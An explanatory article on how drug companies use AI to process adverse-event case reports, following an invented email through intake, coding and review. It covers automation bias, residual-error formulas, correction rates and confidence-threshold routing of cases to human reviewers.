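# Human review and automation bias in AI-assisted drug safety case processing

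## How drug safety cases are processed and where people check the machine

Pharmacovigilance is the work of identifying, assessing and preventing harmful effects of medicines. Safety problems often emerge only after a medicine goes on sale, so regulators require drug companies to record the suspected side effects that patients, doctors and others report. The structured record of one patient's suspected reaction is called an individual case safety report, or "case". The company licensed to sell the medicine, known as the marketing authorisation holder, is legally responsible for the case and for sending it to regulators on time.

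Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, report that their agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand more directly from the public. Companies have turned to AI to read, sort and code such reports, and a human reviewer checks, corrects or approves the output. It is hard for outsiders to tell how widely companies use AI for this work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), written by regulators, company staff and academics under the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes much of the research as experimental or at pilot stage. It adds that companies may rely largely on vendors' software that nobody has described in public.

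### One email, from intake to submission

Companies divide the work differently, but the steps are roughly intake, data entry, coding, assessment, quality control and submission, in that order. In an invented example, a woman emails a drug company's helpline on Monday 1 June 2026. Her 71-year-old mother started taking the company's arthritis tablets in early May. On 26 May she "went yellow" and the hospital kept her in for four nights. She had also fallen the day before and hurt her wrist. The daughter gives her name and asks whether the tablets could be to blame.

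At intake, a person or software has to recognise the email as a case. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) is the EU text of an international standard and took effect there on 18 March 2026. It sets four minimum criteria for a case: an adverse event (or certain other observations, such as an overdose), a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The email meets all four. An age or a sex is enough to make the patient identifiable, provided it points to a specific person, and the daughter's name is enough for the reporter.

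AI already helps with this sorting at some companies. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), a Newsweek article tied to a video series presented by the contractor Cognizant, describes how the drugmaker GSK uses AI and conventional automation to classify incoming reports, set priorities and route them, while specialists make the medical decisions. A person can move a misrouted message to another queue, but only if somebody opens it. The daughter's email ends in a question, so software could file it as a product enquiry, and the safety team might not see it. Ball and Dal Pan want human review here because missed events can mean missed safety signals (early signs that a medicine may be causing a harm), while false ones add noise that makes real signals harder to find.

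The reporting deadline runs from day zero, the date on which anyone working for the company, including contractors, has enough information to see that the four criteria are met. If an outside firm runs the helpline and forwards the email on Thursday, day zero is still Monday. According to the European Medicines Agency's *EudraVigilance* page, companies must send EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected reactions, serious cases from anywhere in the world and non-serious cases from within the European Economic Area. The agency's time limits are 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for non-serious ones, so the report for this email is due by 16 June if the case is serious and by 30 August if it is not.

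An error in a single date field can therefore hide a late report. The European Medicines Agency calculates lateness from the date entered for the most recent information. If the software wrongly enters Thursday 4 June, the company will work to a deadline of 19 June, and a report that is three days late will appear to be on time.

Someone also has to check whether the case is already on file, since the hospital doctor may have reported the same episode. Duplicate detection is one of the older uses of AI in case processing. According to CIOMS, some organisations have used it routinely since at least the 2010s. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization's global database all have such systems. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites tools that cut the manual work by up to 60%. The software proposes a likely pair,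 and a reviewer can compare the two records before linking them.

Data entry comes next. The mother's age, the medicine, the dates, the outcome and many other details go into separate fields in a standard electronic format. The record must keep the reporter's own words alongside the company's interpretation. AI can extract these details and pre-populate the fields, which means filling them in before the reviewer opens the case. The reviewer then checks the fields against the email and corrects any errors.

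How good is the extraction? Wu and colleagues ran a small pilot on about 800 FDA reports, holding back a fifth for testing, and on a separate set of vaccine reports. They scored the results with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the machine's extractions that are right, and recall is the share of the true items that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

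BioBERT, a small language model trained for the task, scored 0.54 on the FDA reports, while the general-purpose model Llama-4 scored 0.42. On the vaccine reports, they scored 0.53 and 0.31. The scoring was sensitive to where each extracted phrase began and ended, so these low scores don't mean that half of all case fields would be wrong. Llama-4 is a 2025 model and had no training for the task, so the gap is weak evidence about what the best current systems could do. Wu and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration.

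"Went yellow" then needs a code from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for adverse events. Jaundice is the sensible choice. A careless match to skin discolouration would keep the case out of a later search for liver problems and could hide a signal. Wu and colleagues cite 87–90% accuracy for ALIGN, a system that generates candidate terms and then evaluates its own choices. That leaves 10 to 13 wrong terms in every hundred, and ALIGN was built for historical clinical trial data, where the wording may be tidier than in a daughter's report. A reviewer can replace a wrong term, but the right one is not always settled. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* found that MedDRA coding of a drug-induced lung condition varied substantially by period, country and type of reporter. Software trained on such records could learn these inconsistencies.

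Seriousness is the field with the most direct effect on the deadline. A case is serious if the event:

- caused death or put the patient at risk of death at the time;
- required a hospital admission or prolonged one;
- caused persistent or significant disability;
- was a birth defect;
- was, on medical judgement, important enough to rank with these.

The patient's four nights in hospital make the case serious, although her daughter never used that word. Software has to infer seriousness from the phrase "kept her in". One seriousness classifier that Ball and Dal Pan reviewed had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.79.

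Suppose the software marks the case non-serious and the reviewer accepts the label. The case joins the 90-day queue, and a quality check finds the mistake on 11 July, day 40. Under the European Medicines Agency guideline, a correction from the company's own quality review does not restart the clock. The original email mentioned the hospital admission, so the report is 25 days late. If the daughter had first mentioned the hospital in a later phone call, the date of that call would have been the new day zero. When a classifier starts to miss seriousness criteria, one remedy CIOMS gives is to have people review every case it has marked non-serious until they understand the fault.

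The company also checks whether the reaction is "expected" by comparing it with the product's official labelling. If staff are unsure, they must treat it as unexpected. In some regions, this decision affects whether a serious case needs a fast report.

A medically trained reviewer then assesses the case as a whole, checking whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, whether the hospital ran the relevant tests, whether something else could explain the jaundice, and whether the timing fits. The email gives no blood results and no list of other medicines, so the company should write back with specific questions. Language models can draft that letter and help with the narrative, which should stand on its own as a chronological account of the patient's medical story. Wu and colleagues warn that a machine summary can be coherent and still omit an important clinical detail or overstate the causal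 link, so the reviewer has to check it against the source.

It is harder to decide whether the tablets caused the jaundice. The company doesn't have to settle this before reporting, because an unsolicited report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter names no cause. But people will want to know eventually, and this is where AI is weakest. In a pilot on a single series of cases, Wu and colleagues found that a language model tended to accept ambiguous cases as fit for a causality judgement where human reviewers would not. Human judgement is an imperfect benchmark, though. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which human assessors fully agreed on a yes-or-no causality classification in only about 61% of cases.

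In quality control (QC), a person checks the finished case against its source. Some companies check every case and others check a sample. QC is the last chance for a person to catch the wrong date or the missing wrist injury before the case goes to the regulator as an electronic file.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human review can take very different forms, which CIOMS describes using terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The reviewer sees the daughter's email beside the filled-in fields and can change any of them before the case moves on. With a human on the loop, the system processes the case by itself, and people intervene in its design and monitor its operation, for example by running QC on a sample. With a human in command, people control the whole undertaking and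 can decide not to use the system for some kinds of case.

One company can use all three kinds of oversight at once. Managers decide to automate data entry but not causality assessment (in command), reviewers confirm each seriousness decision (in the loop), and a quality team tracks the error rate of the duplicate finder (on the loop). CIOMS acknowledges that the boundaries differ between sources, and its executive summary classes a machine result that a person checks afterwards as "on the loop". So a buyer can learn little from a product's label without knowing which fields a reviewer must look at.

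A bigger gap is that the definition of "human in the loop" concerns the ability to intervene, so a reviewer who approves case after case without opening the source email still meets it.

### Automation bias and the errors that get through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough independent checking. CIOMS discusses it together with automation complacency, and describes how people's attention is drawn towards the machine's output and how they monitor that output too little, especially when other tasks compete for their time.

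In case processing, a reviewer can accept a wrong output or miss something the software failed to flag. For example, the screen may show "skin discolouration" where the email says "yellow", and the reviewer confirms the entry because the two seem compatible. If the software extracts the jaundice but leaves out the fall, no entry on the screen looks wrong, and the reviewer will find the wrist injury only by reading the email as if the software had not been there. Roughly speaking, the reviewer has more wrong entries to reject when the software's precision is low and more gaps to notice when its recall is low.

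The effect of review on the final record comes down to a short formula. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, the share of items it gets wrong, and *d* the detection rate, the share of those errors that reviewers find and correct. Then:

residual error = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Say the software codes 1,000 terms and gets 100 wrong, so *e* is 0.10. Reviewers correct 80 of the 100, so *d* is 0.8. Twenty wrong terms remain, a residual error of 2%. The formula holds only if reviewers never change a right answer into a wrong one and *d* is calculated over all machine errors, including those in cases that nobody opened.

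Ball and Dal Pan propose that the human and the AI together should do at least as well as the human-only process they replace. If people working alone get a share *h* of items wrong, the combined system meets this standard when *e* × (1 − *d*) is no larger than *h*, which means *d* must be at least 1 − *h*/*e*. With *e* at 0.10 and *h* at 0.03, reviewers must catch at least 70% of the machine's errors. A company that knows only *e* can't tell whether it meets the standard, and measuring *d* takes separate work.

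Treating *d* as fixed while the software improves is also risky. CIOMS notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, citing research on visual search rather than on drug safety staff. Suppose a better model cuts *e* from 0.10 to 0.02, and reviewers, who now seldom see a mistake, catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. The model makes one-fifth as many errors, but residual error only halves, from 2% to 1%. If the reviewers stopped checking, it would return to 2%.

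### How far automation has come

In 2022 Ball and Dal Pan argued against full automation mainly on performance grounds. Published F1 scores for extraction tasks ranged from 0.36 for finding the passage that describes the adverse event to 0.91 for identifying the reporter's occupation. They thought that using the output without human review would require a score close to 1.0, with the exact figure depending on how much harm a mistake could do. They judged such scores unlikely in the near term and considered a human in the loop both necessary and desirable. As a further test of readiness, they suggested that experts should find no obvious pattern in the machine's errors and that the errors should resemble disagreements among experts.

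In August 2026, Wu and colleagues, all FDA staff and Ball among them, again rejected full automation and favoured hybrid systems, but their argument now rests on whether a task is "computable". By this they mean that people can define its inputs and outputs, trace the steps between them and judge the result by reliable criteria. Completeness checks and duplicate detection come close to meeting this standard, and structured extraction is increasingly suitable. Causality assessment does not qualify, because experts have never written down in enough detail how they do it. Wu and colleagues favour a design in which a large language model coordinates smaller models, rules and dictionaries, the individual steps of these components are logged, and humans oversee final decisions.

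This objection is stronger than the one from 2022. Models have improved a great deal since then, and better models can close a gap in F1 scores, but they can't by themselves supply an agreed right answer where human assessors disagree in about four cases out of ten. Wu and colleagues concede a lot on the routine steps, though, and expect the boundary to move as models and evaluation methods improve.

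Both papers are opinion pieces by FDA staff, not agency policy, and both propose using human reviewers to make an imperfect machine safe. Wu and colleagues say that reviewers must be competent enough with AI to evaluate its output critically instead of just accepting it. Neither paper reports a value for *d*.

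## Case fields filled in by the machine before review

A reviewer who opens a pre-populated case sees a form that already looks finished. For the daughter's email, the form would show the mother's age, the tablets, the dates and the jaundice. The reviewer must decide whether each entry is right and whether anything is missing. How many errors the reviewer catches depends partly on how the software produced the entries and what it shows beside them.

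### From the email to the filled-in form

CIOMS describes one such pipeline, which a drug company built to test OpenAI's GPT-4 on case intake. Software cleaned up the source documents, GPT-4 extracted the details into a template, and a final step matched those details to the values each field allows.

The clean-up turns emails, scanned forms and other documents into uniform text. The company also removed personal details before the text reached GPT-4. The model can't use anything lost at this stage. In the example, the redacted email still has to show that a named person wrote it, because an identifiable reporter is one of the four minimum criteria for a case. Long documents can lose much more. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a trial of machine summaries of research papers, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) gave the model only the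 first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of an average one.

The template is a list of named fields in JSON, a text format that other software can read, with hints about where in the document each detail usually appears. The wording of these instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes a data extraction platform tested on four sets of clinical papers, reports that changing the model or pipeline moved F1 by only a few points, while the way people specified the task made far more difference. For the email, a useful hint under "hospital admission" would be to count phrases such as "kept her in". The template also needs room for several events. If it has only one slot for the reaction, the model will record the jaundice and omit the fall.

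Recent models can still drop items when they extract everything in one pass. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 12 rows of results from a cancer trial, but left out two rows and made at least one error in each of eight rows. A multi-agent version, which split the work into smaller steps for the same model, recovered the whole table. This is a single table, chosen to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

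Next, the software converts the extracted text into permitted values. "Kept her in" becomes a tick against hospital admission, and "early May" becomes a month without a day. Wu and colleagues favour fixed terminology and automatic format checks because they keep the output within limits and let people review discrepancies systematically. But a permitted value can still be wrong. Nothing in the email shows whether the mother recovered, yet if the software infers "recovered" because she was in hospital for only four nights, the entry will pass every format check.

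The reviewer then sees the form beside the source. In the GPT-4 test, the redacted source documents had references and highlighting for the key terms the model had extracted. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues, in *From Text to Signal*, describe a similar system for finding cases in the medical literature, where each structured record comes with supporting quotes. Highlights and quotes save the reviewer a search, but they show only that the words are in the document. *ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from research papers, states this limit explicitly. The system's best configuration produced a fully matching value, with at least one excerpt located in the paper, for about 71% of items. A person still had to judge whether the excerpts supported the values. With the daughter's email, software could date the jaundice to 25 May and highlight "the day before", a phrase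 that is in the email but refers to the fall.

Finally, the reviewer accepts each entry, edits it or adds something the software missed.

### Checking instead of typing

Someone entering a case by hand starts with the email and finds a field for each detail, whereas a reviewer with pre-populated fields can start with the form and look back at the email for support. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *EndoExtract*, saw this change when they built a system that extracts data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis, in which tissue similar to the womb lining grows outside the womb. A participant in their workshop described the work as "checking and correcting" and felt that highlighted evidence made it safe to skim some sections. Numbers still took effort to check because the participant had to work out what each one referred to in the report. Another worry raised in the workshop was that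 highlights and automatic checks would give false reassurance and encourage too much skimming. Only four experts took part, so this is evidence about how the work feels, not about how many errors people miss.

Working from the form makes omissions especially hard to notice. If the form lists "skin discolouration", the reviewer can question that entry and compare it with the quote. If GPT-4 overlooks the fall, the form looks exactly as it would for a patient who had never fallen. The reviewer can find the missing event only by reading the email for things that are not on the form, which is much of the work that pre-population was supposed to save.

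Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, describe software that fills a research database from hospital notes. They acknowledge that a value the software misses is "invisible to the annotator" and want future versions to let people add such values directly. When they benchmarked two language models, neither found any value for three of the variables, including family history of cancer, although the patients' records contained this information.

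Flagging empty fields solves part of the problem. The participant in Li and colleagues' workshop asked for this, and preferred a blank to an unsupported guess. A flag on an empty "outcome" field would prompt the reviewer to look for the outcome or write back to the daughter. It wouldn't help with the fall, because the software creates fields for a second event only after detecting one.

### What 2.4 corrections per case can show

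The GPT-4 test is the most direct evidence from drug safety. CIOMS presents it as "Use Case A" and cites a 2025 paper by Roemming, Hauben, Wannhoff and colleagues, *How LLMs can advance safety case intake*, in Therapeutic Advances in Drug Safety. Roemming and Hauben both work for the German drugmaker Merck KGaA and were members of the group that wrote the CIOMS report. This is therefore a company's account of its own project.

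The company chose representative cases and randomly assigned four experienced professionals either to enter the data by hand or to work with fields that GPT-4 had filled in. It recorded how long they took on each source document. Pre-filling the fields saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case, which implies roughly 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the software. With only four people, one unusually fast worker could account for much of the difference.

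CIOMS also gives match scores for the extracted fields, averaged over the cases of each type. These averages ranged from 85% to 100% for reports from clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes, which companies run to help people who take their medicines. The range was 67% to 100% for cases from the medical literature, but that sample was too small for firm statistics.

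On average GPT-4 extracted 69.4 data points per case, and 2.4 of them needed manual correction. That is 3.5%, and it is tempting to conclude that the software was right 96.5% of the time. But 3.5% is a correction rate, the share of entries that reviewers changed. It depends on the reviewers as well as on the machine. With *e* for the machine's error rate and *d* for the detection rate, as before, let *w* be the share of right entries that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

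correction rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

The correction rate equals the error rate if reviewers catch every error and make no wrong edits (*d* = 1 and *w* = 0), or if wrong edits happen to make up for missed errors. If reviewers make no wrong edits but catch only 80% of the errors, 2.4 corrections per case mean that GPT-4 made 3.0 errors per case and 0.6 remain. If they catch half, it made 4.8 errors and 2.4 remain. If reviewers approved every case unread, the correction rate would be zero however many errors GPT-4 made.

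Wrong edits have the opposite effect on the estimate. If 0.4 of the 2.4 changes per case replaced a correct value with a wrong one, reviewers fixed only 2.0 errors per case and added 0.4 new ones to any they missed.

Omissions make the 3.5% correction rate even harder to interpret. The 69.4 data points include only what GPT-4 extracted, so they exclude any event it overlooked, and CIOMS does not say whether adding such an event counted as a correction. The low match scores also seem inconsistent with so few corrections. They could reflect a few difficult fields, differences in wording that reviewers accepted, or errors that nobody corrected.

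The correction rate can change even when the software stays the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check pre-filled emissions figures from company reports, and found that they corrected fewer when a correction took extra work. A falling correction rate could therefore mean that the model has improved, or that corrections now take more work, for example because the edit screen requires a comment.

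The company could measure *e* by comparing GPT-4's output with the finished cases only if people had produced those cases independently. Otherwise, the finished cases would contain every machine error that the reviewers accepted, and each of these would count as a match. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) demonstrates this effect in an experiment with 410 people who labelled text. Models scored significantly better against labels chosen by people who could see the models' suggestions. The labels were subjective, so the effect is probably weaker for something like a patient's age.

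According to CIOMS, the company can use reviewers' corrections as feedback to refine its instructions to the model. Errors that reviewers miss never enter that feedback, so the software may keep making them.

### Larger tests from outside drug safety

To find out whether pre-population makes the final record better or worse, researchers need an independent answer key and a comparison with people working alone. The closest large test comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect data from all the studies on a medical question. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, made this comparison within six ongoing reviews. In one process, a version of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The other process used only people. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from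 63 studies, and adjudicators judged the results without knowing which process had produced which data.

The AI-assisted records were 91.0% accurate and the human-only records 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% of items in the AI-assisted records and 2.7% in the human-only records, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently.

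The assisted process thus meets the standard that Ball and Dal Pan proposed for drug safety, that the human and the AI together should do at least as well as people alone. This doesn't establish that the reviewers were good at catching Claude's errors, because the comparison is between finished records. A 9.0% residual error could come from an accurate model whose few errors the reviewer mostly missed, or from a poor model whose many errors the reviewer mostly caught.

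Missed items were the most frequent error both with and without AI assistance. In the AI-assisted records, 99.2% of items were right, but the records captured only 89.4% of what the studies reported. People working without AI did slightly worse on both measures, so pre-population did not create the omission problem here, though it did not remove it either.

Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, checked the unreviewed output of a commercial tool that extracted data for a review of the costs of pancreatic cancer. On average, 72.9% of items were correct, 13.4% were wrong, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. Wrong values outnumbered missing ones in this unreviewed output, whereas missing items were the main type of error after review in the work of Gartlehner and colleagues. We would expect this difference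 if reviewers are better at removing wrong values than at filling gaps, but the tools and tasks also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a June 2026 protocol, describes a very similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, covering 100 trials in children. It has no results yet. The adjudicator will look only at items on which the two processes disagree, so nobody will notice an item that both miss, and the study could overstate the accuracy of both.

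In one of several smaller tests, Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians review some patients' records by hand and others with pre-filled values. Ishikane and colleagues ran a randomised trial with five reviewers, using papers on mpox, a viral disease. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two researchers used a specialised model called LEADS. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* covers records of eye surgery.

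| Test | Model or tool | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 91.0% | 41 minutes per study (median) |
| Neuse and colleagues | MedGemma 3 | 68% | 89% | about 5 minutes per patient |
| Ishikane and colleagues | OpenAI o3 | 100% | 100% | 7.9 minutes per paper, not statistically significant |
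| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | LEADS | 80% | 85% | 31 seconds per task |
| *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* | OphthoACR | 82.3% | 97.1% | not compared here |

None of these tests found that assistance lowered accuracy, but the perfect scores in the mpox trial are weak evidence because only nine of its 20 tasks used the model. Even if each assisted task had a one-in-five chance of containing an error, all nine would be error-free about 13% of the time.

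The large gain that Neuse and colleagues found may not carry over to a short email. Their patients had a median of about 270 notes each, and a person searching them by hand may stop at the first plausible value, so software that finds the relevant notes helps a great deal. The daughter's email takes a minute to read, so the software would save less searching. Long hospital records attached to a case would be a closer match to the notes in their study.

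The eye surgery figures also allow a rough estimate of *d*. On basic items, such as surgery dates, the software was 96.5% accurate by itself and 98.9% accurate with a human reviewer, so review removed about 69% of the errors. On advanced items, such as complications after surgery, the software made more errors and review removed a smaller share of them, about 40%, as the error rate fell from 7.4% to 4.4%. These estimates assume that the figures with and without review cover the same records and that reviewers introduced no new errors.

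### How many fields to fill

In the GPT-4 test, the model filled in all the test fields and people checked all its output. This saves the most typing, but the reviewer has to check about 69 entries per case, nearly all of which are probably right.

Li and colleagues also have software fill every field, but they require a person to review only the five that call for clinical interpretation. More than 150 others, mostly measurements, go through unreviewed unless somebody chooses to open them. The split reflects the views of two research assistants, who trusted the software with numbers and doubted its interpretive language. But trust is a poor guide to accuracy. In the pancreatic cancer review, the tool got 25.4% of cost items wrong, compared with 8.9% of patient characteristics. In drug safety, a wrong receipt date can hide a late report, so a company that copied this design would need to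 require review of some dates. Li and colleagues caution that their split may not suit other clinical work.

A company could instead let software fill only the low-risk fields and leave the rest blank. Ishikane and colleagues took a similar approach. Their model summarised each paper, and the reviewers wrote the assessment and proposed the clinical response themselves. For the daughter's email, software might enter the mother's age and sex and leave the events and their seriousness to the reviewer, who would then have to read the email properly and would probably come across the fall. This would save less time than having software fill every field.

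Software can also prepare suggestions and keep them hidden until the reviewer asks. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) gives some indirect evidence on this design from a laboratory study of 18 clinicians marking up medical notes. Software either recommended labels for the medical concepts in a note or pre-populated the annotations. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Domain Experts Mediate Model Errors but Take Less Initiative". In this task, initiative would include adding concepts that the software had missed. A recommended label is useful only after someone has found the concept, so recommending labels leaves more of the search to the clinician, as hidden suggestions would.

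A further step is to have a person extract the data first and the model check it afterwards. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a research team that used GPT-4 this way to avoid automation bias, with a person settling every disagreement. The team still had to do all the initial extraction by hand.

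## Confidence thresholds that decide which cases a person sees

In the GPT-4 test, people checked every entry but changed only 2.4 of about 69 per case. A company can save reviewers more time by letting some entries through unreviewed. The software gives each output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the company sets a threshold. Outputs below the threshold go to a person, and the rest skip review. For the daughter's email, "jaundice" at 0.97 might skip review while the onset date at 0.62 goes to a reviewer. Companies can route single fields or whole cases this way.

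This works only if the wrong outputs tend to get the low scores, which depends a good deal on how the software produces them.

### Where the scores come from

Software that chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as "serious" and "non-serious", normally calculates a probability for each label, and this probability can be used as the confidence score. One common design averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of past reports.

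A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* describes a system that uses these probabilities as scores. It highlights any measurement, anatomical location or description of disease that scores below a set threshold, and a physician must check it. But a token's probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. A model might split its probability between "jaundice" and "icterus", two names for the same thing, and give both a low score even though either would be right.

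Software can also run the same prompt several times and measure how well the answers agree. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for scoring language model output, includes this method. If nine of ten runs code "went yellow" as jaundice, the score might be 0.9. A model that misreads the email the same way every time will get a perfect score. The company doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, but it pays for ten runs instead of one.

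The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tried this with GPT-5-mini at the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and 96% of its ratings were 8 or higher. Scores this close together give a company little basis for choosing which cases to send to a person.

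### What a score of 0.9 should mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the outputs with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To test this, researchers sort outputs into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

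Here *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in group *b* and *N* is the total. If software gives 1,000 fields a score of 0.95 and 900 are right, the error is 0.05. For whole patients, Oni and colleagues measured an error of 0.278 for scores based on GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and 0.058 for their own method.

A calibrated score is useful for routing only if it also separates right outputs from wrong ones. Software that is right 95% of the time could give every output a score of 0.95, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the company choose which outputs to check. A common measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen item from one category scores higher than a randomly chosen item from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

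Confidence scores calibrated on one kind of report may not be accurate for another. For example, scores that are accurate for doctors' typed reports may be too high for emails from relatives. A company would therefore need to repeat the calibration test when its report sources, products or model change.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that *p* is the chance that an output is right. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing it, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *d* the detection rate, as before. Review prevents an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*, and it is worth doing when this exceeds *c*. The threshold is therefore:

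threshold = 1 − *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

If a check takes one minute, a wrong code causes the equivalent of 50 minutes of trouble, and reviewers catch 80% of errors, the confidence threshold is 0.975. If a missed seriousness label causes the equivalent of 1,000 minutes of trouble, because the report may be late, the threshold rises to about 0.999. A single threshold for every field would send reviewers too many cases for some fields and too few for others.

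If *d* falls to 0.4, the threshold for the wrong code drops from 0.975 to 0.95, so under the formula the company should send reviewers fewer cases because they catch fewer errors. The arithmetic is correct, since a check that catches little isn't worth much, but the sensible response is usually to improve the checking.

CIOMS also bases the balance between missed items and false alarms on how serious each kind of error is. In duplicate detection, for example, a company can flag more pairs if a person will look at each one, but should be more conservative if the software will remove suspected duplicates by itself before a statistical analysis.

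The harm from a missed safety signal is hard to quantify, so many systems set the threshold without estimating it. A 2015 paper, *Machine learning to assist risk-of-bias assessments in systematic reviews*, proposes accepting the model's rating when it is at least as likely to be right as a human reviewer's. *AdaSwitch3D*, a paper on software that outlines breast tumours on scans, uses a threshold that sent 20% of validation cases to a person. The paper acknowledges that this controls the amount of review, not the share of failures caught. In *Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification*, the threshold for the component that reads incoming reports rises from 0.60 for low-risk cases to 0.90 for critical ones, but these values are illustrative and unvalidated.

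### The errors a routed system leaves behind

With routing, errors can reach the final record in two ways: nobody looks at the output, or somebody looks and misses the mistake. Let *u* be the share of outputs that go unreviewed, *e*ᵤ the error rate among them, and *e*ᵣ the error rate among the outputs that people review. Then:

residual error = *u* × *e*ᵤ + (1 − *u*) × *e*ᵣ × (1 − *d*)

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 coded terms are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. The company now wants people to review only 300 of the terms.

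| Terms sent to a person | Wrong terms among them | Wrong terms corrected | Wrong terms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 300 with the lowest scores, if the scores are useful | 70 | 56 | 44 |
| 300 at random | 30 | 24 | 76 |

The useful score cuts review by 70% but more than doubles the number of wrong terms left, to 44. Reviewers never saw 30 of them, so better reviewing can't remove those.

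Routing makes it harder to meet Ball and Dal Pan's standard of doing at least as well as people alone. If people working alone get 3% of terms wrong, the combined system can leave no more than 30 wrong terms in 1,000. Routing might make reviewers somewhat better, since 23% of the terms they see are now wrong instead of 10%, and people are less likely to miss errors when errors are common. But they would still have to catch every error sent to them to stay within that limit.

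### From fields to a whole case

A high score on every field can leave a surprisingly doubtful case. Suppose a case has 69 fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors in different fields are independent. The chance that the whole case is right is:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

For a 95% chance that all 69 are right, each field would need to be about 99.93% reliable.

Errors are probably not independent, because a badly scanned or confusing document can spoil many fields at once. If each field is still right 99% of the time, the share of entirely correct cases could range from 31%, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of cases. A company therefore has to count the entirely correct cases directly, because it can't work out their share from field scores alone.

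Multiplying the field scores also makes long cases more likely to go to review, because they have more fields. Oni and colleagues found this when they multiplied GPT-5-mini's stated scores. Nearly all the scores were close together, so a patient's combined score depended largely on the length of the treatment history. A company could reduce this effect by routing cases based only on the few fields that affect the deadline or the medical assessment. Five such fields, each 99% likely to be right, would all be right about 95% of the time if their errors are independent.

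None of these calculations covers an event that the software overlooked, such as the mother's fall, because a missing event has no score.

### Confident mistakes and the GSK guardrails

Suppose the software wrongly labels the daughter's email non-serious with a score of 0.99. The case passes any threshold below that, and the higher the score, the less likely a person is to see the case. Language models seem prone to this kind of mistake. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of language models that assess drug-induced liver injury, warns that fluent answers can appear decisive even when evidence is weak or missing.

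The most relevant test comes from the drugmaker GSK, which paid for the work and employed most of the team. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, trained a language model called mt5-xl to turn Japanese safety reports into English narratives. Drug safety experts reviewed 210 translations and judged 73 clinically accurate. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence of how well a current one would translate. The test is still useful because the team built three automatic checks, or "guardrails", around the model and compared their output with the experts' findings.

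One guardrail converts the incoming document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then measures the distance to the most similar reports from the training data. A document far from all of them probably isn't a safety report, and the system can discard it or flag it for a person. Hakim and colleagues tested this by mixing in 25 extraneous texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUC was 0.80, meaning that an extraneous text scored as more unusual than a genuine report about 80% of the time. This is too weak for discarding documents automatically. An informal email from a worried daughter might also score as unusual, and if the software discarded it, the company would miss a reportable case.

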